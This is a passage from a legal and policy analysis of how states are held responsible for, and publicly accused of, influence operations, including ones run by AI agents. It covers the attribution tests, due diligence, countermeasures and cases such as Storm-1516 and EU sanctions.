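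The choice of test would matter if the ministry paid the marketing firm an annual fee, approved its general strategy and received monthly reports. That might be enough under the overall control test to attribute everything the firm did for the ministry, but under effective control an accuser would still have to connect the ministry to the port campaign in particular. The tribunal developed the overall control test for armed groups, however, and a court might well refuse to extend it to a marketing firm.

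### Four versions of the port campaign

If ministry staff run the agents themselves, Article 4 applies and nobody has to prove control over each post. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) argues that autonomy doesn't change this, because the rule doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine performed the act. The remaining difficulty is showing that the agents belonged to the ministry.

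If the ministry hires the marketing firm instead, the contract is the best evidence. An order for 300 accounts posing as dockworkers who support the lease is an instruction to do exactly what the firm did, so there is no need to prove that the ministry controlled the firm. An order for "communications support" is much weaker evidence of such an instruction.

Automation could make this kind of case easier or harder. If a ministry logged in daily to a dashboard like BBS Bilisim's and chose the fake accounts' next targets, it would probably have effective control, and the software might record its choices. But a client could order only a result, such as ten more points of support for the lease, and leave the method to the firm and its agents. The less the client specifies, the harder it is to say that the client instructed any particular post.

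Suppose the firm's agents then invent the story that the union leader takes bribes. A state that gives lawful instructions to private people generally isn't responsible if they carry out those instructions unlawfully. Attribution depends on whether the lie was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. Inventing a scandal seems incidental to a covert smear campaign, but not to a contract for printing leaflets. But if the ministry had effective control of the operation, the lie counts as the ministry's conduct even if the firm ignored an instruction.

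In a third version, the ministry gives money and a ready-made set of agents to local citizens who already favor the lease. This resembles the Nicaragua case. The state is responsible for its support if providing it breached an obligation, but it is not responsible for the group's posts. AI complicates the comparison because an instruction file determines much of what an agent does, whereas people choose whether to follow a manual. If the ministry wrote the file and the citizens only started the program, an accuser could argue that the posts followed the ministry's instructions. No international court has ruled on a case like this.

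Finally, the ministry might run the agents itself and tell them to avoid personal attacks, but one might attack the union leader anyway. The Commission wrote Article 7 for people and institutions, and an agent is neither. But the accuser may not need Article 7, since the ministry operated the system and its output is therefore the ministry's conduct, just as firing a shell is the army's conduct even if the shell misses its target. Spain's argument from 1898 is a good reason to reject the excuse, because any state could add "do not defame anyone" to its instruction files and cite that line later.

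### The case for a looser test

Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2025), in *State Outsourcing of Information Operations*, argues that the existing tests let states avoid responsibility by hiring contractors. In his example, which he says is not hypothetical, a state hires a contractor to run an anti-vaccination campaign on social media during a pandemic. Any law empowering the contractor to act for the state stays hidden in a classified contract, so Article 5 does not help attribute the campaign to the state. An official review then finds that officials had too little control over the contractor and gave no instructions in any specific operation, which seems to rule out Article 8 as well. He suggests that this apparent incompetence may be deliberate.

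Mackenzie-Gray Scott would return to an earlier version of Article 8, under which the question was whether somebody was "in fact acting on behalf of" the state. Instructions, direction and control would still be evidence of this, but other links could count too. He also raises the complete dependence test as a possible alternative. That test would be of little use against a firm like LKM Company, which probably had several customers and could survive the loss of one.

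He is right that effective control is a poor fit for contractors, because clients seldom supervise a contractor's daily work. But Article 8 also covers instructions, and a state that commissions an anti-vaccination campaign has given instructions to run it. If the contract became public, the existing rule would probably be enough. The main obstacle in his example is secrecy, and an accuser using the older test would still need evidence about the same classified contract.

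The older test would help more when investigators can prove payment and a shared purpose but not an order, as when a ministry pays for results. It could also make states responsible for too much. If a ministry funded a genuine advocacy group whose staff created fake accounts on their own initiative, a court would need some way to decide that they weren't acting for the ministry.

An accuser can also focus on the official who signed the contract. That official is part of a state organ, so commissioning the campaign is an act of the state, whatever the contractor does next. This doesn't make every post an act of the state, but if commissioning the campaign breached an obligation, the state is responsible for that breach.

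### Whether an agent is just a tool

The simplest view is that autonomous agents are equipment, and whoever deploys them is responsible for the results. Critics reply that autonomy opens a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but nobody meets the conditions for blame. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) makes a version of this argument about military agents. A commander might ask an agent to find out which truck is carrying a hostage. The agent interprets the request, chooses sensors and changes its plan as new data comes in. Davidovic argues that human judgment becomes ineffectual in the parts of the process where such agents operate, even though a person set the goal.

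Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that identity, authorship and accountability become much harder to trace when a few people run many agents. On Moltbook, about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million agent accounts, or nearly ninety accounts each.

Neither argument defeats the tool view where a state organ runs the agents. Davidovic's argument is about whether a person exercised judgment over a particular act, which matters for blaming that person but not for Article 4. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a problem of evidence, which may prevent an accuser from finding the responsible state but doesn't mean that no state is responsible.

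The gap is more serious when a court wants to hold an individual criminally responsible. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judgment in the Blaškić case, which rejected negligence as a basis for a commander's liability and required information that put the commander on notice of crimes. Knowing that some risk existed wasn't enough. The statute of the International Criminal Court is broader and also covers military commanders who "should have known". But an agent may act too fast for any warning to reach anyone beforehand.

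Autonomy can also matter to a state's responsibility, because some obligations depend on what the state intended. If a ministry's agent calls for riots at the port without being told to, the call is still attributable to the state. But the state might argue that it breached no obligation because it never meant to force the coastal country into anything.

Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that would make a state responsible for harm an autonomous cyber weapon causes within the limits of its authorization, even if nobody approved the individual target. The state could avoid responsibility by showing that its system scored above a threshold for human control and that the harm came from an action outside the programmed limits. The score measures how well the state understands the system, how well it can predict, stop, and later audit the system, and whether it has time to step in.

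Few states could use this exception soon. None of the 11 real operations that Nayak and colleagues scored came close to the threshold. They gave an imaginary, well-governed system 0.91, enough to pass a threshold of 0.875, but three instances of a language model scored it between 0.80 and 0.82. The exception would still weaken the current rules for systems that state organs run, because Article 7 doesn't excuse an organ for exceeding its limits. The threshold also comes from the law on military attacks, so the exception would need a different one before anyone could apply it to propaganda.

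### The Tripartite Attribution Framework

Malik and colleagues use the Tripartite Attribution Framework, also designed for autonomous cyber weapons, to separate three findings that people often merge. Technical attribution identifies which state's system acted. Operational attribution identifies who deployed it, ideally from an authorization record. Command attribution identifies a commander who knew or should have known what kinds of acts the system would carry out and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones. The table gives their assessment of three cyber operations from the public record.

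| Operation | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges | Strong | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
| NotPetya, destructive Russian malware that spread worldwide | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon, China's long-term access to US infrastructure | Weak | Undocumented | Unresolvable |

The separation is useful because it prevents good forensic work from being treated as evidence of who gave the order. But it doesn't match the law of state responsibility very well. For NotPetya, Malik and colleagues rely on an American indictment of six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. If the indictment is right, the officers belonged to a state organ, and little more is needed to attribute their conduct to Russia under Article 4. An accuser doesn't have to produce a record of the authorization or identify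 a guilty commander.

The framework fits influence operations even less well. Its technical and operational findings might lead investigators to the marketing firm that owned and started the agents, but the ministry's responsibility would depend, under Article 8, on its relationship with the firm. Malik and colleagues set that article aside because they focus on systems that state organs deploy. Command attribution takes its standard from the law on war crimes and other grave offenses, which doesn't cover posing as a dockworker. To adapt the framework, investigators would need to add a finding about who instructed the operator.

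Malik and colleagues also want governments to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous cyber weapon for offensive use. The notice would at least create a record outside the executive, though outsiders might never see it. Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six national oversight systems they examined, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today.

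### Whether the campaign breaks a rule

Wheatley (2019) observes in *Regulating the Frontiers of Hybrid-Warfare* that for years international lawyers concentrated on cyber warfare and paid less attention to operations that fall short of force. *Influence Operations & International Law*, an article in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, finds that no treaty or specific customary rule directly addresses influence operations. It treats them as presumptively lawful under the rules on force, human rights and armed conflict unless they cross relatively high thresholds.

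The most promising rule for an accuser is the prohibition of intervention. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice defined a prohibited intervention as one that uses coercion on matters a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The port lease is such a matter. Coercion is harder to establish. The court called it "the very essence" of prohibited intervention, and its examples involved armed force or support for armed groups.

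The fake dockworkers deceive voters about who is speaking, but the voters can still reject the lease. On the traditional view, this is dishonest persuasion. The argument for coercion is stronger if the accounts tell union supporters that the vote is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday, because those who believe it lose their vote without changing their minds.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by a group of international lawyers, similarly distinguishes coercion from persuasion and propaganda. Its experts thought that sending propaganda into another country doesn't generally violate that country's sovereignty, but that propaganda designed to stir up civil unrest would probably be prohibited intervention.

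In 2016 the US State Department's legal adviser said that a cyber operation that interferes with a country's ability to hold an election, or manipulates the results, would be a clear violation. That covers attacks on voting but does not clearly cover attempts to change voters' minds. In 2020 New Zealand gave the example of a long, coordinated disinformation campaign that significantly undermines a state's public health efforts in a pandemic. By that standard, the anti-vaccination campaign Mackenzie-Gray Scott describes might well be a breach. Germany said in 2021 that disinformation could amount to intervention if a state deliberately used it to incite violent upheaval and significantly impeded an election.

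States also disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can violate without coercion. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he wasn't persuaded it was. France took the opposite view in 2019, as did the African Union in a common position in 2024. Such a rule would help most against intrusions into computers. It is harder to apply to the port campaign, in which the accounts used a foreign company's platform largely as the company intended.

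Human rights law requires states to respect the freedom to hold opinions and the right to vote in genuine elections. But a state mainly owes these duties to people under its jurisdiction, and most governments and courts wouldn't accept that a state has jurisdiction over foreign voters merely because they read its messages. Lawyers have proposed reading these rules more broadly, and have also argued from a people's right to self-determination. Henning Lahmann surveyed state practice and official statements in 2020 and found too little uniformity to conclude that the customary rules had changed.

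A thousand automated posts that are individually harmless might together form one unlawful campaign. Article 15 recognizes breaches that consist of a series of acts, but only where an obligation defines the series as wrongful. Scale or the use of AI agents does not by itself turn lawful persuasion into coercion, though scale could help to show that a campaign prevented people from voting or caused unrest.

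On the prevailing view, the ordinary port campaign is probably lawful under international law, even if a ministry ran it. A campaign that sent voters to the polls on the wrong day or set off riots would probably be unlawful.

### Responsibility for looking away

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop someone else, even without proof that it controlled them. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove that Albania had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible in 1949, because the minelaying couldn't have happened without its knowledge and it had failed to warn the ships. The court said that states must not knowingly let others use their territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers call the effort this requires "due diligence".

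*World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) describes how the International Court of Justice held Serbia liable for failing to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, where over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims died, but not for committing it. The court could find this because the Genocide Convention contains a duty to prevent genocide. No treaty contains a comparable duty to prevent influence operations.

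A state's control of its territory doesn't prove that it knows what happens there. In the Nicaragua case, the United States accused Nicaragua of letting weapons pass through to rebels in El Salvador. The court noted that the United States and El Salvador hadn't managed to stop the traffic either, despite extensive American surveillance, and found it unreasonable to demand more of Nicaragua. The same reasoning would protect a state if a server on its territory were running an open-weight model and no platform or intelligence agency had noticed.

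If the coastal country warns its neighbor, with the marketing firm's address, a list of accounts and the evidence connecting them, and the neighbor does nothing for six months, the neighbor can't easily claim that it didn't know. But the warning has to be detailed enough to act on. The United States had refused to give Nicaragua details that would have helped it stop the arms traffic, saying that this would expose its sources, and the court noted that it therefore could not assess the evidence.

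States also disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace. The *Tallinn Manual* treats it as binding for operations with serious adverse consequences, but doesn't interpret it as requiring states to monitor all the traffic on their networks. France and Germany also support a binding rule. Israel and New Zealand said in 2020 that they weren't convinced one had developed specifically for cyberspace. Even if the rule is binding, the question of breach remains. If the port campaign would have been lawful for the neighbor's own ministry, the neighbor has no clear duty to stop a private firm from running it.

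### Proof, and the price of being wrong

International law has no single standard of proof for attribution. In 2007 the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, because the charge was so grave. A court would probably ask for somewhat less in a case about fake accounts, but none has said how much less. Few such cases are likely to reach the International Court of Justice, because it can hear a case only with the consent of the states involved, as it recalls in its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007).

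The Nicaragua case gives some idea of what evidence the court would accept. Nicaragua submitted a second manual, on sabotage, and said that it too came from the CIA. The court refused to attribute the manual to the United States because the only evidence was newspaper reports. The New York Times's account of the Iranian agent network would face the same problem, since much of its evidence for state backing comes from unnamed officials. Malik and colleagues also cite the *Tallinn Manual* for the view that tracing an operation to government computers is usually not enough alone.

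Circumstantial evidence can still help. The court inferred that some weapons had passed through Nicaragua to El Salvador before early 1981, partly because Nicaragua had quickly closed an airstrip after the United States complained. If 300 dockworkers stopped posting the day after a private complaint to the ministry, that would be similar evidence. It would be stronger if nobody else, including the platform, knew about the complaint.

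A country that is sure of its case may take countermeasures, which are acts, such as suspending part of a trade agreement, that would otherwise break its own obligations to the responsible state. Under Articles 49 to 54, countermeasures must be proportionate and must aim to make that state comply with its obligations, not to punish it. They can't involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The country normally has to demand that the other state stop, then give notice and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent measures to preserve its rights.

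Article 49 permits countermeasures only against a state that "is responsible". A reasonable but mistaken belief isn't enough. If the coastal country blames the wrong state and suspends the agreement, it commits a wrongful act of its own and may owe reparation.

Even a good attribution leaves considerable legal risk. In the earlier example, a stylistic clue raised the probability that state A ran a campaign to 87%. If the injured country also thinks it has an even chance of persuading a court that the campaign was a breach, the probability that its countermeasure is lawful is 0.87 × 0.5, or just under 44%, assuming the countermeasure is proportionate. This may be partly why governments prefer responses that are lawful whether or not there was a breach, such as expelling a diplomat.

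UN members have also agreed on voluntary norms for such disputes. A group of government experts recommended in 2015 that states consider all relevant information after a cyber incident, including its wider context and the difficulty of attribution. The group said accusations against states should be substantiated, and that an operation's origin on a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. It also said states must not use proxies to commit wrongful acts. A second group added detail in 2021, advising states to weigh an incident's technical features, scale and effects, and to consult the other states involved.

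These norms are easier to apply to a hacked ministry than to a fake dockworker, partly because governments disagree about whether the UN discussions should cover online content. Russia and China have long wanted the UN to treat it as a security matter, while Western governments fear that this would justify censorship. In July 2025 a UN working group open to all members agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to take over the discussions in 2026. The forum can develop the norms further, but it cannot decide whether an accusation is correct.

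## How governments decide to name a culprit

No international body routinely checks the accusations states make against each other, so each government decides for itself what to say. A government may know who is responsible and keep quiet. In April 2018, Dutch officers caught four members of Russian military intelligence (the GRU) in a car near the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its computer network. The Dutch government expelled the men but did not announce the case until October, when officials showed the press the men's passports and a receipt for a taxi ride from the GRU barracks to the airport in Moscow.

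Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, use this case to show that the decision to name a culprit depends on much more than proof. The Dutch had caught the men in the act, so naming them revealed little about Dutch methods. Going public would have been much harder if the same information had come from inside the GRU's computers. The story also didn't leak, which let the Dutch choose the date and coordinate with Britain, whose intelligence services had warned them.

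### Reasons to speak

Suppose the coastal country's government learns, a week before the port vote, that the dockworker accounts are fake and that the neighboring state's trade ministry paid for them. The most urgent reason to speak is to warn voters, but the warning doesn't have to name the ministry, because voters can discount a fake dockworker without knowing who paid for him. A warning about hacking can work better if it names the state, because the people warned have something to repair. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said that network administrators fix a weakness faster when they hear that a state's spies are using it.

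Sanctions do need a name, and so does a request that allies or the UN condemn somebody.

Naming a culprit also shows other states what a government objects to, and Egloff and Smeets warn that those states may read long silence as acceptance. But the case has to suit the purpose, and the Dutch case was a poor one for setting a norm because Western agencies also spy on international organizations. A government that runs its own covert influence operations would have the same problem with the port campaign. Egloff adds in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* that naming has different effects in the short, medium and long term, so an accusation that comes too late to help voters may still help establish a rule.

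Disclosure can directly harm the operator if it exposes tools that took years and millions of dollars to build. An operator who uses common tools loses little. Most people running AI agents on a downloaded model and purchased accounts are probably in this position, although they would have to buy new accounts.

Egloff and Smeets mention a less noble motive as well. Agencies compete for money, and a famous case helps to justify a budget.

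### Reasons to stay silent

Governments usually stay silent to protect their sources. If the coastal country knows about the ministry because it intercepted a phone call, an accusation may prompt the minister to change phones. Diplomacy can favor either silence or an accusation. The United States unsealed charges against five Chinese military hackers in 2014 while the two countries were preparing a presidential summit, and Egloff and Smeets think the charges helped push cybersecurity up the agenda. The same charges might have wrecked the talks in another year.

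An accusation can also draw attention to the operation. Some observers think Iran expanded its influence operations partly because the publicity about Russia's operations showed how much attention they could attract. Egloff and Smeets report this view without testing it, and Iran had other reasons to expand.

Fear of looking partisan is the reason for not naming a culprit that is most specific to influence operations. Fake accounts usually favor one side in a domestic dispute, so a government that exposes them helps the other side, which may be its own. Hedling and Ördén (2025), in *Disinformation, Deterrence and the Politics of Attribution*, argue that research borrowed from cybersecurity has neglected this problem. A government can't measure how much harm a campaign is doing to public debate or predict how much harm an accusation would do.

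Their main example is the 2016 US election. On December 29, seven weeks after the vote, President Obama imposed sanctions on Russia for interfering, and the intelligence agencies published their assessment on January 6. A Senate committee later found that his administration had tempered its response partly because it feared it would appear to favor one candidate and would undermine confidence in the election. Donald Trump was already calling the election rigged, and once in office he blamed Obama for having done too little.

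Hedling and Ördén also discuss Germany's 2021 election, in which false stories and doctored nude images targeted the Green candidate, Annalena Baerbock. Reports linked the campaign to Russian state actors and media, but the government didn't publicly blame Russia for it. Parts of the German press had also questioned whether a mother could be chancellor, so an accusation might have seemed aimed at domestic critics as well. Hedling and Ördén infer the government's motives from timing and public documents, and insufficient evidence could also explain its silence.

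Before the vote, both governments blamed Russia for hacking but held back from attributing the propaganda. On October 7, 2016, US agencies said they were confident that Russia had directed the theft of emails from American political organizations, and in September 2021 Germany blamed the GRU for phishing attacks on politicians. Hacking is easier to condemn than propaganda because a government can do so without appearing to judge anyone's opinions.

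Governments can also let somebody else name the culprit, which Hedling and Ördén call "diffused attribution". During the COVID-19 pandemic, many European governments faced protests against their own restrictions. If they had named a foreign culprit themselves, they might have seemed to be calling the protesters foreign agents. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, named Russia and China instead. This spared national leaders some of the risk, but EU DisinfoLab objected that most of the false claims came from inside the EU.

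### Who does the naming, and in what words

Governments have no common format for official accusations. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* compares 164 of them (109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan) and finds no clear shared understanding of how to make them responsibly. These accusations concern cyber operations, but governments' statements about influence operations differ just as much.

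France separates the investigation from the accusation. VIGINUM, the agency that detects foreign digital interference, is part of the SGDSN, the prime minister's defense and security secretariat. VIGINUM publishes long technical reports, often with lists of websites and archived posts, and the foreign ministry decides whether to condemn a state.

The EEAS introduced an "exposure matrix" in 2025 to sort channels by their connection to a state. Official channels and state-controlled outlets have open ties. State-linked channels hide theirs, and state-aligned channels behave like part of a state's network without any confirmed tie. Readers can tell from the label how much doubt there is about the connection, but only if they know that "aligned" is the weakest of the four.

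Egloff and Smeets reproduce a finer scale, by the researcher Jason Healey, with ten degrees of state responsibility. It runs from a state that forbids an operation and will help to stop it to a state that carries it out with both its own forces and hired proxies. An accuser could use the scale to say that a ministry "shaped" the port campaign by supporting it but didn't "order" it, though governments seldom commit themselves this precisely.

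The UK government's *Profile GRU cyber and hybrid threat operations* links operations to particular GRU units. For some incidents, officials use the phrase "widespread credible evidence indicates", and they often add which country made the attribution and when. In 2025, for example, France attributed the 2015 sabotage of the broadcaster TV5 Monde to GRU Unit 26165. The UK government blames the same unit for hacking Emmanuel Macron's campaign and leaking more than 21,000 emails two days before the 2017 French election. These notes help readers separate Britain's own conclusions from those it repeats, although the "widespread" evidence may come from many reports that share one origin.

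The United States once had the largest set of institutions for this work but cut them back sharply in 2025. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, accusing it of censoring Americans. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced she would cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated intelligence on the subject, and move its core work elsewhere in her office.

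American agencies still investigate influence operations. They published their own assessment after the 2020 election, but in September 2026 the public learned their conclusions about the Iranian and Chinese agent campaigns from unnamed officials cited in the New York Times.

### Storm-1516, from technical finding to sanction

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that spreads staged videos and deepfakes through throwaway accounts, paid influencers and fake news sites. VIGINUM documented 77 of its campaigns between August 2023 and March 2025. In one, the operators copied the website of Macron's coalition during the 2024 parliamentary campaign and offered people a €100 "Macron bonus" for their votes.

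In its May 2025 report, VIGINUM separates what it established from what it only suspects. It considers proven the involvement of John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who moved to Russia in 2016. It tied at least 293 websites to a network called CopyCop through similarities in how they were registered, configured and used. The network grew around sites that Dougan publicly claimed as his own, such as badvolf.com. This is strong evidence that he ran the websites, and outsiders can check much of it because VIGINUM lists the domains.

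VIGINUM describes only "proximity" between Storm-1516 and two other groups, the remnants of Prigozhin's influence network and the circle of Aleksandr Dugin, the nationalist philosopher who founded the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. In two cases, Storm-1516 promoted websites within days of their registration, and VIGINUM attributes those websites with high confidence to Prigozhin's old network. VIGINUM concludes that the two operations must have coordinated, but coordination doesn't show that they had the same boss.

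The link to the Russian state is weaker still. The Washington Post had obtained documents in which a European intelligence service accused Yury Khoroshenky, supposedly an officer in GRU Unit 29155, of paying for and coordinating the operation. The service said he sometimes used the surname Khoroshyovsky. VIGINUM found that the program for a 2022 conference, where Dougan also appeared, listed a Yury Timofeyevich Khoroshyovsky as the center's deputy director. It also found leaked personal data that gave the GRU's headquarters as the address of a Yury Timofeyevich Khoroshenky.

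These details make it more likely that a GRU officer worked at the think tank under a false name. They don't show what he ordered or paid for, and VIGINUM wrote that it couldn't confirm a direct role for him or his unit.

The official accusation came on the same day, in the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025). The ministry called Storm-1516 an "attack group created by Russia as part of its information war". That claim went further than the technical report, in which VIGINUM called the operation Russian and found that people close to the government were involved, but didn't establish that the state had created it. A few lines later, the ministry wrote more cautiously that the group was "reportedly linked" to a network of people and organizations in Russia.

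The first sanctions had come before the French report. On December 31, 2024, the U.S. Treasury announced sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and its director, Valery Korovin, in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*. Treasury said that the GRU had paid for a server running AI tools, a network of at least 100 websites, and part of the rent on the apartment that housed the server. If true, this would be strong evidence of state responsibility, but Treasury published no payment records or messages.

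The EU sanctioned Dougan a year later. In *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025), the Council of the European Union wrote that he "is publicly accused" of running CopyCop and that reports link him to the GRU. It concluded that he "is responsible for, implementing, supporting or benefitting from" Russian policies that threaten democracy. Any one of these grounds is enough, so the Council didn't have to decide whether he took orders. Britain sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in the same month.

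| Date | Institution | What it said about the GRU | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | U.S. Treasury | The GRU directed and paid for the center's work | No underlying documents |
| May 6, 2025 | VIGINUM | A GRU role is possible but unconfirmed | The conference program and leaked data |
| May 6, 2025 | French Foreign Ministry | Nothing | VIGINUM's report |
| December 15, 2025 | Council of the European Union | Reports suggest Dougan receives Russian support and direction | Reports that the Council doesn't identify |

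These attributions may share much of their evidence, so they may not be independent confirmations. VIGINUM relied on the Washington Post's documents and Treasury's announcement for the alleged GRU link, then looked for supporting evidence. The Council relied on reports by others. If the European service also gave its documents to Washington, most of the case for GRU control comes from one agency that has never published them. The case against Dougan is much stronger because several research groups had independently traced the websites.

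### Who else is under sanctions, and why

In October 2024, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024) created the EU's sanctions regime for Russian "destabilising activities", which covers sabotage and hacking as well as influence. The first list, that December, named 16 people and three organizations, according to The Record's *EU issues first-ever sanctions over 'Russian hybrid threats'*. The EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* notes that the EU extended the regime to physical assets in May 2025. The EU froze the listed parties' assets, banned the listed people from entering its territory, and barred its citizens and companies from giving money to any listed party.

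In December 2025, the EU added 12 people and two organizations to the list. It accused one of the organizations, the International Russophile Movement, of spreading destabilizing narratives for the Russian government (Ukrainska Pravda, *EU expands sanctions against Russia due to hybrid and cyber threats*, 2025). On the same day, the EU made it possible to sanction people for information manipulation tied to Belarus (Agence Europe, *EU Council extends scope of sanctions regime to cover hybrid activities*, 2025). It added four more people for information manipulation in March 2026 (EEAS, *Russian hybrid threats*, 2026). Politis' *EU Imposes New Sanctions Over Russian Hybrid Threats and Disinformation* gives a later total of 69 people and 19 organizations.

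Many of these listings don't reveal a hidden culprit. Of the 12 people added in December 2025, only Dougan was accused of running a network of fake sites. Three were GRU officers accused of hacking. Five were well-known Russian foreign policy analysts, and three were commentators, including Jacques Baud, a former Swiss colonel. The Council said it listed Baud because he appears regularly on pro-Russian programs and spreads conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Ukraine arranged its own invasion to join NATO. It didn't allege that anybody in Russia paid or directed him.

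The public can easily check these reasons because Baud speaks under his own name. But a person can repeat Russian arguments sincerely, and the Council's case against Baud would be the same if he did. Sanctions like this make it harder for governments to argue that they object to deception rather than opinions, the distinction that justifies exposing influence operations.

Britain and the United States give short official reasons too. Britain sanctioned the Social Design Agency, one of the companies behind Doppelganger, in October 2024. In July 2025 it added three leaders of African Initiative, a Russian outlet it accused of running information operations in West Africa, and that December it sanctioned Rybar, the network whose election interference proposal OpenAI found. Treasury's December 2024 action also covered an Iranian organization, the Cognitive Design Production Center. It said that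 the center had planned operations for Iran's Revolutionary Guards since at least 2023, but didn't describe a single account or post. (American prosecutors publish far more when they bring charges or seize websites, as they did with Doppelganger.)

France gave more detail in a hacking case in July 2026. CBS News' *France to summon Russia's ambassador over "sabotage and espionage"* (2026) reports that France accused the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, of running a campaign against at least ten European countries, and that the EU and Britain announced sanctions alongside France. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frankrike innkaller russisk ambassadør etter påståtte dataangrep mot Europa* reports that the French foreign minister announced measures against nine people and four organizations but wouldn't elaborate on television. French security agencies published a technical document the same day, which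 *Opération Turla* (Baba Aissa, 2026) calls rare. No agency has published anything comparable about a campaign run by AI agents.

Sanctions may also fail to keep people from seeing the material. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) cites a Reporters Without Borders finding that most mainstream chatbots will retrieve content from sanctioned Russian state media when asked.

### Should governments have to show their evidence?

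The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have argued that public attribution is a political decision, not a legal one. Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, agrees that a state may say nothing. But she thinks international law should require a state that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the claim.

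Her standard depends on what people can do with the evidence, so a government could meet it without publishing everything. VIGINUM's finding about Dougan would probably meet it, because anyone can look up the domains. Treasury's claim about the apartment rent would not, because outsiders cannot test it.

Eichensehr supports a rule requiring governments to back their accusations with evidence, partly because lawyers can't work out what states accept as lawful online unless they know what states are doing, and unsupported accusations are a poor record of that. American law already requires probable cause for accusations made through an indictment, but she thinks accusing a government may require stronger evidence.

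The most serious objection is that the rule would encourage governments not to name a culprit. If the coastal country's only proof is an intercepted call, it would have to expose the source, break the law or let the ministry escape blame. It could still warn voters that the accounts are fake, which would reduce the harm without naming the sponsor. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency", meaning that states explain only part of their reasoning. States could follow that standard more easily than the rule, but they could also evade it more easily.

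Cross-checking works less well for influence operations than for malware, because many victims and security firms may have copies of the malware. A rule based on corroboration would work only if outside researchers could see platforms' login records.

An independent attribution body could provide that access. Companies and think tanks have proposed several such bodies for cyberattacks, including one proposed by the research institute RAND in 2017 that would have excluded governments from membership. University of Oxford researcher Florian Egloff also argues that trust requires international mechanisms, because attributions by states and companies often lack transparency and can't be verified.

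An independent attribution body would have trouble getting evidence. It couldn't force a platform to open its records or an intelligence agency to share an intercept, and it might take a year to reach a conclusion that voters needed in a week. If it were the only recognized authority, an accused state could present the body's failure to reach a conclusion as an acquittal. For influence operations, the body would have to examine political speech, so every side would fight over its membership.

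Eichensehr would have an international body supplement the existing mix of governments, companies and researchers rather than replace them. This seems right, as long as the others investigate separately. In the Storm-1516 case, a body with access to the European service's documents could have told readers how much of the GRU claim rested on those documents.

### What a government would have to show about AI agents

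If the coastal country says that the neighboring ministry ran the dockworker accounts with AI agents, it is making several claims that each need their own evidence. Researchers could confirm that the accounts belong together if they had the posts and some of the login data. To show that agents ran them, the government could release parts of the instruction file and the logs. A log entry that contains the text of a post and is timestamped seconds before the post appeared would be hard to explain unless the log came from the system that ran the accounts or somebody copied the post into it afterward.

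Because text files are easy to forge, people would also need to know where the seized files came from. The cloud company that rented out the server could confirm that the files had been on it. The government could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint on the day it seized the files. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. When the government later released the files, anyone could check that they hadn't been edited since the seizure, but this wouldn't prove that they were genuine to begin with.

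None of this would identify the ministry. The government would still need evidence of a payment or an order, or a witness, just as it would if people had written the posts. It should also say whether it is accusing the ministry of launching the agents, ordering the smear of the union leader, or only paying a firm that did both. An accusation that "the ministry's AI" spread the smear would not make this clear, and a ministry that had only paid the firm could truthfully deny launching the agents or ordering the smear.

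Governments will often rely on companies for the first part of such a case. Eichensehr observes in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that attributions by companies and other outsiders are often faster and more detailed than official ones, and cover cases where governments stay silent. They can also protect a government from accusations of partisanship. But a company usually identifies only the operator. When Meta reports links to "actors in Iran" and a government says "Iran", the government is making a claim that Meta didn't, and should say what evidence supports it. If it has no evidence of its own, it should quote Meta's wording.

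Claims from unnamed officials are weaker evidence, even when they are true. The New York Times could judge how much its sources knew, but its readers can't tell whether five officials had all read the same intelligence report, how confident the analysts behind it were, or whether anyone disagreed. Newspapers have exposed real operations this way, and a leak may be the only way to learn what a government would prefer not to say. But because the government never made the claim officially, no agency has to defend it, and a later administration can abandon it without issuing a correction.

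## Whether uncertain attribution can still deter

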